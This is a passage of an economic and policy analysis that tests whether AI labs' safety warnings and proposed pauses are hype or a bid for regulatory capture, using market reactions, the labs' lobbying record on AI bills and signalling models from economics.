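On 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had spoken in favour of a slowdown, the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell by 0.48% and the Nasdaq Composite by 0.55%, according to The Business Times' *US stocks*. Chipmakers did much worse, with two funds that hold their shares losing 4.4% and 5.3%, according to Asianet Newsable's *S&P 500, Nasdaq, Dow Drop On Chipmaker Weakness, Treasury Yield Pressure*.

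*Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports an explanation from Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson. He said that if progress slows, companies such as Microsoft and Google can stop building data centres and collect the returns on those they have, while the firms that sell them chips lose orders. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta did rise that morning, though Amazon fell.

The share price movements fit poorly with the hype reading. Intuit rose by 5.6% and Autodesk by 4.4% in early trading, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Stocks Drop On Calls For A Global Slowdown* (2026). AI threatens the business of both software companies, so investors who took the warnings as proof of its power should have sold the shares. The gains suggest that investors expected AI to advance more slowly. Shares in cybersecurity firms also rose, so some investors apparently believed in the danger and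 looked for companies that would profit from defending against it.

None of this isolates the effect of the warnings. The yield on ten-year US government bonds passed 5% that day for the first time since 2023, and higher yields tend to hurt expensive technology shares. Oil prices were also climbing. SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell by 10.7% in Tokyo, but Altman had just said that OpenAI would probably not sell shares until the following year. Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave the loudest warnings, were not yet listed, so nobody could observe how the weekend affected their value.

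On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to close at $106.45. Tech Trenches gives a gain of about 7%, but that figure comes from the morning. Shortly after 11 a.m. in New York, finanzen.ch put the gain at 7.83%, so about half of the day's rise came later. Tech Trenches takes the jump to mean that investors did not see the delay as a cost.

At least one other group of buyers had no choice, because the index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, and funds that copy an index must buy whatever enters it. The investment bank Berenberg estimated that funds tracking the major indexes would buy more than $19 billion of Anthropic shares in the first month, according to Wang (2026), in *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indices*. Traders knew this was coming and could buy early. The shares had climbed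 about 11% on Friday 27 November, before the essay, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026).

Index buying does not guarantee a rise, however. SpaceX fell by nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq 100 in July, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026). Anthropic's shares were also rising because investors guessed that November's revenue had beaten expectations and had heard that the company was about to publish something on the security of encryption.

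The encryption news did arrive, and it fits the mechanism in the hype reading better than the essay does. On 30 November Anthropic said that an internal Claude model had produced new results on the mathematics behind some modern encryption. On 3 December, after US agencies had said that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", the shares rose another 7.1%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). If investors were paying for an alarming ability, it was one that Anthropic had demonstrated in published papers, which are much stronger evidence of power than a warning about a model nobody can see.

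### What a proper event study would need

Economists measure the effect of news on a share price with an event study. They first estimate how the share normally moves with the market, using a long run of ordinary days before the news. If M is the market's return on a given day, the share's expected return is *a* + *b* × M, where *a* and *b* come from those earlier days. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one, and it is evidence that the news moved the price only if it is large compared with the share's usual unexplained movements.

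Anthropic had traded for six days before 30 November, far too few to estimate its normal volatility. In that time the shares closed 17% above the offer price, fell as low as $73.85 and rose 11% in one session. On that record, a standard deviation of 8% a day for unexplained movements seems plausible. A 15.9% rise would then be just under two standard deviations, about where statisticians would start to call a move unusual, before allowing for the index funds.

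The test also requires information that investors did not already have. Investors had known of the delay since the October prospectus, before anyone could trade the shares on an exchange, so the opening price already reflected it. Only the January date, the 14-day rule and the proposals for legislation were new on 30 November. A careful study would look at prices in the minutes around the essay's publication and compare Anthropic with other companies that MSCI added on the same day.

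One event would still not be enough. If a share's daily noise is 8%, detecting an average effect of 2% would take about 64 separate warnings, because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of events. Four would be enough for a share with daily noise of 2%, but companies with less volatile shares, such as Alphabet and Microsoft, earn most of their money from things other than frontier models, so a warning about AI would move their shares less.

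Even a reliable price rise could have several causes. Investors might think the model is more powerful, expect rules that favour the company, or judge that a careful company is less likely to suffer a ruinous accident. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), another aktiencheck.de article, mentions that investors may have expected better treatment by regulators as a possible cause of the November jump, but adds that outsiders cannot tell which cause was decisive. To separate the causes, a study would have to compare warnings that came with a request for legislation, warnings that did not, and announcements of new capabilities without a warning.

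## Testing the charge that safety rules protect the leading labs

According to the moat charge, a leading lab benefits from a safety warning when the warning leads to a law. For the charge to be true, the rules that leading labs favour must burden their competitors more than the labs themselves, and the labs must favour the rules for that reason. This charge is easier to test than the charge of hype because lobbying leaves a public record.

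### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains why companies sometimes welcome regulation. In 1976 Yandle, an economist, joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a US government body, to review rules that other agencies proposed. To his surprise, industry representatives did not always oppose the costly ones, and some feared he would get rid of them. He came to think that businesses want "protection from competition, from technological change, and from losses", and that a carefully written rule can give them this while the public thinks the rule serves only the public interest.

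His example was laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for them on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The two groups did not need to conspire or even like each other. Regulators were content too, because a blanket closure is easy to enforce.

The investor Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI in a June 2023 essay, calling the people who fear AI Baptists and the companies that would profit from regulation bootleggers. "The Baptists are naive ideologues, the Bootleggers are cynical operators", he wrote, and he expected the bootleggers to win (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Yandle was more careful when he wrote about AI a year later in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*. Altman had asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license powerful AI systems. Yandle allowed that this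 "may well be altruistic—who can know?", but pointed out that OpenAI could gain if it helped set the standards that everyone else had to meet.

The same person can be both Baptist and bootlegger, sincerely supporting a rule while also profiting from it, as Gavin Baker suggested of Amodei. Evidence that Amodei is sincere therefore weakens the hype charge more than the moat charge.

The analogy is imperfect, though, because bootleggers ignored the Sunday law, whereas a lab that asks for compulsory audits will have to pay for its own.

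### How a firm can gain from a rule that it must obey

In the same year, Salop and Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) showed how this could work in a market with one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. At any given price, the dominant firm can sell whatever customers want beyond what the fringe supplies. If a government rule, for example, raises the fringe's costs, the fringe supplies less and the dominant firm can charge more. Even if the rule also raises the dominant firm's costs, that firm gains if, at its existing level of sales, the price rises by more than its own average cost.

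For a small change, their model gives this price rise:

price rise = *F* ÷ (1 + *d* ÷ ((1 − *m*) × *s*))

Here *F* is the rise in the fringe's marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit) and *m* is the dominant firm's market share. When the price rises by 1%, customers cut their purchases by *d*% and the fringe increases its supply by *s*%. If *m* is 60%, *d* is 1 and *s* is 2, the price rises by *F* ÷ 2.25. A rule that adds 9 cents to the fringe's marginal cost for a product that sells for a dollar then raises the price by 4 cents, and the dominant firm gains as long as the rule adds less than 4 cents to its own average cost.

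The gain is smaller when customers can easily do without the product. It disappears if the rule does not apply to competitors, because their costs do not rise.

Safety audits and compliance lawyers are mostly fixed costs, which a company pays whether it has a hundred customers or a million. If complying with a safety law cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be about 0.03% of revenue for a firm earning $65 billion and 20% for one earning $100 million. Mark Zuckerberg admitted in 2018 that new rules "might be harder for a smaller company getting started", according to Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026).

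But a fixed cost does not make it more expensive to serve one more customer, so it does not raise prices directly. The big firm is $20 million worse off unless the rule drives small firms out or deters new ones from entering. Say the $100 million firm closes and the big firm wins half of its customers, keeping 50 cents of each extra dollar after the cost of running the models. It gains $25 million, which covers its compliance bill. If three big labs instead share all of those customers equally, each gains about $17 million, which is less than its $20 million bill. They would need a second small competitor to close to recover the cost.

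Measuring the cost against revenue also exaggerates the burden on a young company, which may have raised billions from investors before it earns much. If the law applies only to firms with more than $500 million in revenue, the $100 million firm pays nothing, and a firm just above that threshold pays 4% of its revenue.

### The case that David Sacks makes

The best-known advocate of the view that safety rules protect the leading labs is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI and crypto czar until March 2026. In May 2025 he said on the podcast he co-hosts that losing control of a superintelligence and mass unemployment were "legitimate things to worry about", but that Anthropic exaggerated them and had an agenda, according to a collection of his remarks on the partisan site Freedom Bunker. In October he accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy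 based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups, as The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported.

By the summer of 2026 the argument was about a federal regulator. One proposal was modelled on FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) writes that he proposed the idea in April and that Google adopted it in June, when Anthropic and OpenAI also published plans for federal oversight. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks said in July that the idea had merit and was better than direct government regulation. In August he called it "a DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences, and predicted that models would wait in line for approval, that China would win, and that the scheme would "become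 pure regulatory capture". He described the self-regulating part as a fig leaf for a new government agency.

Of David Sacks's arguments, the most awkward for the labs came on 13 September, the day after Amodei's first essay on pacing. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI already led the industry, so they could slow down without anyone's permission if their unreleased models frightened them. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes the post at length. He told the companies to stop asking for an approval process "that supersedes product liability" and for evaluators to police competitors who were not at the frontier. He also disputed the independence of METR, which he said had close ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. He said the labs would earn goodwill if they slowed down unilaterally, but if they made their preferred rules a condition, "we'll know this was just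 another bid for regulatory capture".

Sacks therefore proposed testing the labs' good faith by whether they would pause without asking for legislation. But he also wrote that slowing down would be "simply good business", since a damaging cyberattack could expose the labs to lawsuits and customers prefer predictable models. So he or others could still accuse a lab that took his advice of self-interest, though not of seeking rules that protect it from competitors.

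Sacks kept up the attack after the midterm elections. On 7 November he forecast that the Democrats who had just won Congress would create a federal AI department with power over releases, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). His main worry in that forecast was censorship. When Amodei published his second essay on 30 November, Sacks returned to the moat accusation, writing that Amodei's "high-minded words" did not match what his lobbyists were pushing for. That claim could be checked, but the quoted post does not identify the lobbying he meant.

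Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column sympathetic to Sacks, makes the fixed-cost argument most plainly. It argues that large companies can afford audits and start-ups cannot, whereas liability grows with what a product does, and that this is why Amodei's September essay called for audits and left out liability. But that omission does not change the law, so a lab that passes an audit can still be sued unless Congress grants an exemption.

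According to the same column, Meta is the most exposed competitor because it gives away open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The column also reports that Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year, so the company could easily afford any plausible audit fee. Any harm to Meta from safety rules would therefore come from what the rules forbid.

That is the open-weight companies' version of the charge, and it's stronger. A lab that runs its model on its own computers can block dangerous requests or withdraw the model, but a developer that has published the weights can do neither. A rule requiring developers to keep control of their models would therefore mean some extra engineering for Anthropic but would end open-weight releases. Sacks made this point in August, when he called the FINRA plan a "Trojan horse" that would put open models at a disadvantage,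 according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026). Olson reports that the chief executives of Nvidia and Microsoft have embraced open-weight models, which are generally cheaper and which companies can adapt with their own data.

However, most of the best open-weight models come from Chinese start-ups. An American audit law would not raise those developers' costs unless the government also restricted the use of their models in the United States. Without that restriction, a company that found compliant American labs too expensive could download a Chinese model instead, so the price rise in Salop and Scheffman's model would be small.

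Bill Gurley, another venture capitalist, has joined Sacks in arguing that a slowdown arranged by the leading labs could freeze their lead. That would happen only if their followers had to slow down too. If only the leaders slowed down, their lead would shrink. A speed limit that starts at a high level of capability would not freeze the lead, since followers could move at full speed until they reached that level.

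According to PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026), Andreessen said that members of the Biden administration told him AI would be "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government" and advised him not to fund AI start-ups. The account is his alone, and he invests in AI start-ups. Even if it is accurate, it would show what some officials wanted, but not that any lab had asked for protection.

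### What the labs backed and opposed

If safety laws protect the leading labs, we would expect those labs to have supported the laws and opposed exemptions for small firms. Their record on five laws and bills is mixed.

| Law or bill | Who has to comply | What the labs did |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force from 2024 | The strictest duties for general-purpose models start at 10^25 computing operations in training; no exemption by revenue | OpenAI and Google sought lighter treatment of general-purpose models during drafting, and so did the French start-up Mistral. In 2025 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code of practice that accompanies the law; xAI signed one chapter; Meta refused |
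| SB 1047, California, vetoed in 2024 | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, then gave cautious support. Musk supported it |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Main duties fall on developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Anthropic supported it. OpenAI said after it passed that it could "live with it" |
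| RAISE Act, New York, signed in 2025 | Similar limits to SB 53, after amendments | Anthropic supported it. Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, funded a political group that campaigned against the bill's sponsor |
| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | Anthropic says that the laws it supports exempt smaller developers | Anthropic supported it |

OpenAI's behaviour is hard to reconcile with a plan to build a moat out of regulation. Altman asked for licences in 2023, but he also said that "regulatory capture is bad, and we shouldn't mess with models below the threshold", according to the DP Tribune. OpenAI had pressed European officials to treat its general-purpose systems more lightly, and in 2024 it opposed California's bill. When Altman testified to the Senate again in May 2025, his message was "worlds away" from his earlier request, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI seems to have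 favoured regulation most when the rules were general and distant. If it had thought licensing would shut out its competitors, it should have been less ready to drop the idea.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of influence, and 13 named direct advocacy. These were the opinions of a small group, and the paper did not measure whether industry influence had changed any law. Still, the interviews show that "capture" can also mean companies serving their own interests by escaping rules, as OpenAI, Google and Meta sought to do when they opposed SB 1047.

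Anthropic fits the moat reading better because it has backed one law after another. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei claims some credit for passing SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. SB 53 also cost Anthropic little. It mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and Anthropic had published such a framework in 2023. Salop and Scheffman describe how a compulsory standard can cost the dominant firm almost nothing but exclude its rivals. SB 53 does not exclude Anthropic's rivals, though. OpenAI and Google had also published frameworks before it passed, and it spares small developers its main duties. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark defended the law by arguing that simple rules with thresholds that protected start-ups could benefit "the entire ecosystem".

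Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 is further evidence against a long-running plan. In July 2024 the company asked California to drop the bill's new state agency and to rely more on penalties after harm than on enforcement beforehand. A firm that wanted a regulator to keep out competitors would hardly have asked the state not to create one. The request was also close to what Sacks and his allies now recommend, which is liability after harm instead of approval before release.

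The charge is strongest against what Anthropic has asked for since June 2026. In that month's essay, Amodei called for compulsory outside testing of models above a threshold of computing power and for government authority to block their release, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) certification of aircraft. Delay is a heavier burden than paperwork, because a lab with several models on sale can wait three months for approval, while a start-up with one model may run out of money. If the threshold depends only on computing power, the rules would also cover a start-up that had spent heavily on training and earned nothing yet. Amodei said that the authority should cover only four kinds of risk and include safeguards against favouritism, which would help but wouldn't shorten the wait.

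Leading labs also have better access to the officials who write the rules. The New York Times reported that the White House briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a planned review process. In *How Anthropic Courted Trump*, Alberto infers that the White House probably left out everyone else, which is reasonable but unconfirmed. The plan became a voluntary scheme.

Close contact with government has not reliably protected Anthropic. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. It says it had about 90 minutes' warning. An executive who hopes regulators will protect his company also has to consider that they might shut off its products. This does not prove that Anthropic's motives are pure, since companies sometimes misjudge such risks, but it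 does reduce the profit that a clear-headed, cynical executive would expect from giving Washington more power.

### Profitable rules that are also good rules

Yandle's theory explains why a rule passes and lasts, but doesn't address whether the rule is worth having. Bootleggers' profits from Sunday closing laws don't show whether the laws reduced drinking. Likewise, an AI safety law that prevents a serious accident may be worth having even if a company gains from it.

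American meat inspection shows that a rule can benefit large companies and still be worth having. Large Chicago meatpackers had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it reopened European markets that had restricted American meat, according to Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, a commentary that makes the moat charge against the AI labs. When Congress passed a stricter law in 1906, the large packers got taxpayers to keep paying the inspectors, and the law extended the requirements to their smaller competitors. The large packers stood to gain from the regulation, but few people now want to abolish meat inspection.

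In aviation, by contrast, a regulator did keep out new competitors. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly which routes, and in 40 years it never approved a new major carrier, as Townhall's column against regulatory capture points out. Congress eventually abolished the board, but the FAA, which checks whether aircraft are safe, survived. An AI regulator could control who enters the market, as the board did, or check safety, as the FAA does, and the label "regulatory capture" doesn't distinguish between the two.

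Sacks disputes that the FAA is a harmless model, saying it takes years to approve new products. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. Both can be right, because a sector can thrive while slow approvals keep its smaller firms out. The details of the law therefore matter more than the comparison with other industries: who must apply, how long the regulator may take, and what happens if it misses the deadline.

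A lab that profits from a rule is still a poor guide to how strict the rule should be or whom it should cover. Legislators can take the lab's evidence about the danger seriously and get advice on exemptions elsewhere.

### Evidence that would confirm the charge

Draft amendments would show better than essays whether Sacks was right about Anthropic's lobbyists. Lobbyists who wanted a moat would ask lawmakers to lower the size threshold, exempt models already on sale, or require a testing method that only the leading labs can carry out.

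Liability rules offer another test of the charge. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let a developer certified by an approved private body use the certificate as a defence in some lawsuits. In those cases, a large developer would replace an unlimited risk with a fixed fee. If a lab supported testing only in exchange for such a shield, critics would have good reason to doubt that safety was its main concern.

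Legislators could also test the charge by offering a version of the rule that keeps every duty on the leading labs but exempts smaller competitors and pays for outside testing with a levy on the largest firms. This version would make the leaders' own models just as safe but would mostly remove the protection from competitors. A lab that cared about the danger would have little reason to withdraw its support, unless it thought the exempt firms were dangerous too. That concern is legitimate for open-weight models, which can be both a competitive threat and a security risk. A lab that wants to restrict them should therefore have to show what its closed models can do that would be dangerous if anyone could download them.

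Once a law takes effect, market data can test the charge. If the law protects the leading labs, companies will stop growing just below its threshold, start-ups will sell themselves to larger labs after crossing it, and prices will rise by more than compliance costs. The New York law takes effect in January 2027, but its duties are light, so even if these signs don't appear there, a system of government approvals could still protect the leading labs.

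## When protective rules would repay a fake pause

A lab might fake a pause to win a protective law if it expects the law to be profitable enough, even if the law ends up benefiting it less than expected. Outsiders judging a pause therefore have to compare what the lab gives up with what it could hope to gain. Economists have had a theory for this kind of comparison since the 1970s.

### How a costly act can carry information

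*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes employers who have to hire people before they can see how well they work. In its example, some applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. Anyone can get education, but it teaches nothing useful. Each unit costs the weaker applicants 1 and the stronger applicants a half, perhaps because the stronger ones find studying easier.

Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A weaker applicant who bought 1.5 units would be left with 0.5, which is worse than taking the low wage. A stronger applicant would be left with 1.25, so only stronger applicants buy the education. Employers then find that their educated workers are better and keep paying them more. Economists call this a separating outcome because employers can tell the two groups apart by what they do. Any requirement between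 1 and 2 units has the same effect.

In a pooling outcome, both groups do the same thing. Suppose half the applicants are weak, and employers pay the average value, 1.5, to anyone with 0.4 units of education and 1 to anyone without. Everyone buys the education because they would lose more in wages without it than it costs, so employers learn nothing from the qualification.

The signal must therefore cost less for people who have the hidden quality. Spence added that this condition is necessary but not sufficient. If education came only in amounts of one or three units, one unit would be too little to deter the weaker applicants, and three would be too much to be worthwhile for the stronger ones.

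Outsiders can't directly see whether an AI lab believes its own warnings. A lab that does believe them loses less on balance from a pause, because it values the added safety.

### The lab's calculation

Take a cynical lab that privately thinks the danger is a fiction. It gains by pausing if

(rise in the chance of a favourable rule × rent) + publicity gain > cost of the pause

The rent here is the regulatory rent, added up over all the years of the rule. A sincere lab can collect the same rewards, and it also values the lower risk:

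(rise in the chance of the rule × rent) + publicity gain + value of lower risk > cost of the pause

These numbers are illustrative. Suppose the rule would be worth $50 billion to the lab. A company with $65 billion in yearly revenue would gain about that much if the rule added 8 cents of profit to each dollar of sales for ten years. Suppose also that pausing raises the chance of the rule by 2 percentage points and earns publicity worth $1 billion. The cynical lab's gain is 0.02 × $50 billion + $1 billion = $2 billion.

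A six-week pause that costs $1 billion is then worth faking, but the cynical lab would lose $6 billion by faking a six-month pause that costs $8 billion. A sincere lab that values the lower risk at $10 billion gains $12 billion from the six-month pause, $4 billion more than it costs. The lab might arrive at $10 billion by estimating that the pause cuts the chance of a $1 trillion accident by one percentage point.

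With these numbers, a pause separates sincere labs from cynical ones only if it costs between $2 billion and $12 billion. If it costs less, both kinds of lab pause, and if it costs more, neither does. Spence's problem with lumps, where signals come only in certain sizes, can arise here too. If a lab could choose only between a six-week delay and skipping a whole generation of models at a cost of $15 billion, it could not prove its sincerity. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) raises the same difficulty for AI developers. They can send cheap signals without changing much of what they do, but a company that sends expensive ones may not be able to compete.

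A pause that cost slightly more than $2 billion would distinguish a sincere lab from a faking one as well as a pause that cost $8 billion. If the cost rises smoothly between the two lengths, it passes $2 billion after nine or ten weeks. Outsiders can only guess how much a lab would gain from protective rules, so they would want some margin above that, but only the safety work done during the pause can justify extending it further. Spence noted that once the weaker applicants have dropped out, requiring more education improves the sorting "not one bit".

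The sincere lab in this example would pause for six months even if nobody noticed, because the reduction in risk is worth more to it than the pause costs. It need not intend the pause as a signal, just as the students in Spence's model need not intend their education as a signal to employers.

Faking the six-month pause would pay off only if it raised the chance of the rule by at least 14 percentage points, because the lab would have to recover $7 billion, after subtracting the value of the publicity, from a $50 billion rent. One company's pause seems unlikely to move a legislature that far. A 2-point rise is more plausible, so the moat reading explains short pauses much better than long ones.

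### When legislators expect fakes

The cynical lab's gain depends on how much its pause impresses legislators, and a six-week pause should impress them less if they know it is worth faking. Denicolò (2008) studied a similar problem in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, where a firm can adopt a clean but costlier technology before any law requires it. The government doesn't know how much the technology costs and would make it compulsory only if it were cheap. The firm that can use it most efficiently adopts it voluntarily, which persuades the government that everyone can afford it. The government then requires it, and the firm gains because complying costs its competitor more.

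Denicolò's real-world examples are DuPont and Arco, which did more than the rules required and called for stricter ones. When California brought tougher gasoline standards into force in 1992, the industry association opposed them, but Arco, the largest firm, supported them.

The result depends on how much the period after the law counts relative to the period of sacrifice. In one of Denicolò's examples, an established firm can adopt the clean technology to keep a newcomer out of its market. If the later period counts less than 0.73 times as much as the earlier one, the firm does not adopt it. Between 0.73 and 3.71, the firm adopts it only if it is cheap, so the government can trust the signal. Above 3.71, the firm has a reason to adopt it even if it is expensive. A lab's pause lasts weeks or months but a law can last for decades, so a lab that could win a protective law may well be in the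 range where it would gain from faking a pause.

In that range, the signal is less reliable but still informative. Some of the firms for which the technology is expensive adopt it anyway, and the government responds only some of the time. The six-week pause can have the same result. Say half of all labs are sincere, and legislators will act only if at least two-thirds of the labs that pause are sincere. Cynical labs can then pause half the time, which makes one fake pause for every two genuine ones. If legislators and the public then respond half as often, a cynical lab's expected gain falls from $2 billion to $1 billion. The pause also costs $1 billion, so the lab does equally well whether it pauses or not.

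In Denicolò's model, the government wants to know the cost of the technology, not the firm's motives. A truthful firm gives the government useful information even though it is seeking profit. Similarly, a lab that kept growing while it tightened its security could show that the precautions are affordable, even if it hoped a law would impose them on its competitors.

Companies also exceed the rules for the opposite reason, to persuade a government that it doesn't need to pass a law. A lab that expected a rule to cost it $50 billion would gain $1 billion by cutting the chance of the rule by 2 percentage points, just as the lab that wanted the rule gains $1 billion by raising that chance. A lab's lobbying would help outsiders tell the two motives apart, because a firm that wants the law is more likely to campaign for it than one that fears it.

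### Rivals who collect without pausing

A law applies to the whole industry, so a lab that paused to win one would share the rent with rivals that kept working. If three labs split the $50 billion equally, each gets about $16.7 billion, and a 2-point rise in the chance of the law is worth only $0.33 billion to the lab that paused. Its total gain falls from $2 billion to $1.33 billion. The six-week pause is still worth faking, but only because the publicity, which the lab does not share, covers the cost. Without publicity, the pause would have to raise the chance of the law by 6 points to cover its cost, compared with 2 if the lab kept the whole rent.

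Each of the three labs would therefore prefer that one of the others pause. Economists call this free-riding, and it makes a regulatory moat a less plausible motive when one lab pauses alone.

It helps much less against that reading when the leading labs pause together, because they also share the costs and none falls behind the others. If a joint six-week pause raised the chance of the law by 6 percentage points, each lab could expect $1 billion in rent, as much as a single lab that kept the whole rent. Unfortunately, a joint pause might also do the most for safety.

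Free-riding affects the sincere lab too. *Who Can Say No* (2026), a paper on who controls the pace of AI, warns that a company that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier "while the world is no safer". A lab that agreed would put little value on the risk reduction from pausing alone, so its calculation would be much like the cynic's. The $10 billion makes sense only for dangers the lab can reduce by itself, such as the theft of its weights or an escape by its own agents. A lab that pauses alone is therefore easier to believe when it names such dangers.

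### Losing the lead

The rent also depends on whether the lab is still ahead when the rule takes effect. A lab that starts four months ahead of its closest rival would still be about two and a half months ahead after a six-week pause. After a six-month pause, it would be two months behind if the rival kept going at full speed. But the rival might also slow down. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a model of competing labs, rivals partly match one lab's slowdown. If the rival slowed by a quarter, the lab would be only half a month behind after the six-month pause.

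If losing the lead halved the rent, the cynical lab's gain would fall to $1.5 billion, and the six-month pause would have to raise the chance of the rule by 28 percentage points to be worth faking. A lab that fell far enough behind could even be one of the companies the rule keeps out. The main weakness of the moat reading, when applied to a long pause by one lab, is that the lab would be giving up much of the position the rule was supposed to protect.

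The rent could also be much larger than $50 billion, and larger for a cynical lab than for a sincere one. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) analyse the similar problem of how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They conclude that simply taking a large loss is a poor way to do it, because an aggressive country has more to gain from being trusted than a restrained one does, and so would always be willing to take the same loss. A cynical lab might likewise exploit a rule more than a sincere one would, by pressing for exemptions or for tests that only it could carry out.

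Suppose the cynical lab would get a rent of $500 billion, while the sincere lab wants a fair rule that would earn it nothing. Both would then gain $11 billion from pausing, the cynical lab from rent and publicity and the sincere lab from lower risk and publicity. Observers therefore could not tell the two labs apart by a pause of any length.

A cost that depends on how the lab behaves later would work better. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, sorts signals by when the sender pays and by whether the payment depends on what the sender does next:

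- Sunk costs are paid at once and never recovered.
- Installment costs are paid over time, whatever the sender does.
- Tied-hands costs are paid later, and only if the sender breaks its word.
- Reducible costs are paid at once, but the sender gets some or all of the money back by keeping its word.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the same four types to AI in 2023. Its examples include public commitments to test models, which tie a company's hands, and spending on testing facilities, which is a sunk cost.

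A pause is mostly a sunk cost, so it doesn't stop the lab from exploiting the rule afterwards. Patell and Guest suggest that a country could instead place assets in escrow with a third party and forfeit them if it broke its promise. A lab could do the same with, say, $3 billion, which it would lose if it lobbied for exemptions that favoured itself. In the original example, a cynical lab would not risk $3 billion for an expected rent of $1 billion. But the third party would need a workable definition of forbidden lobbying, which would be hard to write, and even this deposit would be too small if the rent were $500 billion.

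### Pauses that cost less than they seem to

A lab that is a year ahead could stop for six months and still lead. If that lead meant the pause cost only $1.5 billion, the pause would be worth faking. A pause announcement is better evidence of sincerity when it comes from a lab in a close race.

A lab can also profit by hiding how little a pause costs it, because its reward depends on what outsiders think the pause costs. Say a six-month pause looks like an $8 billion sacrifice, but the lab would have spent most of those months waiting for new chips anyway, so it really loses $0.5 billion. If the pause gains it $2 billion, it makes a $1.5 billion profit. A large sacrifice may also impress legislators more than a small one. If the apparent $8 billion sacrifice raised the chance of the rule by 6 points, the lab's gain would double to $4 billion. A pause could also be cheap for a lab whose progress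 had stalled.

New chips can also shorten the delay a pause causes. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers a pause agreed between the United States and China. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner. A lab's own supply of chips can also grow during a pause. If a training run would have taken 12 weeks and the lab has 50% more chips when it restarts, the run might take about 8 weeks. A six-week pause would then delay the finished model by only two weeks.

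This is how each change affects a pause that outsiders believe will last six months and cost $8 billion:

| Case | Cynical lab's gain | Real cost | Worth faking? | Rise in the chance of the rule needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $2 billion | $8 billion | No | 14 points |
| Three labs share the rent | $1.33 billion | $8 billion | No | 42 points |
| Losing the lead halves the rent | $1.5 billion | $8 billion | No | 28 points |
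| The rent is $500 billion | $11 billion | $8 billion | Yes | 1.4 points |
| The lab is a year ahead | $2 billion | $1.5 billion | Yes | 1 point |
| The lab was waiting for chips | $2 billion | $0.5 billion | Yes | None, because publicity covers the cost |

### What the model leaves out

A company can be entirely selfish and still believe that its technology is dangerous, though the model treats a lab as either cynical or sincere. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms that care only about profit choose how fast to develop AI. When neither is ahead, both pause as long as their capabilities are not too far above a safety threshold, and race once they are well past it. Countries can also pause together in the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), and a mutual pause lasts more easily when the winner's advantage is smaller. A firm that pauses to protect itself from a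 disaster is telling the truth about the danger, so a legislator can learn as much from its pause as from one by a more public-spirited company.

A lab can also have mixed motives. Suppose a pause costs $4 billion, and the lab expects $2 billion from rent and publicity and values the lower risk at $3 billion. Neither benefit would justify the pause alone, but together they do. Critics could truthfully say that the lab would not have paused without the prospect of a reward, and the lab could truthfully reply that the danger was also necessary to its decision.

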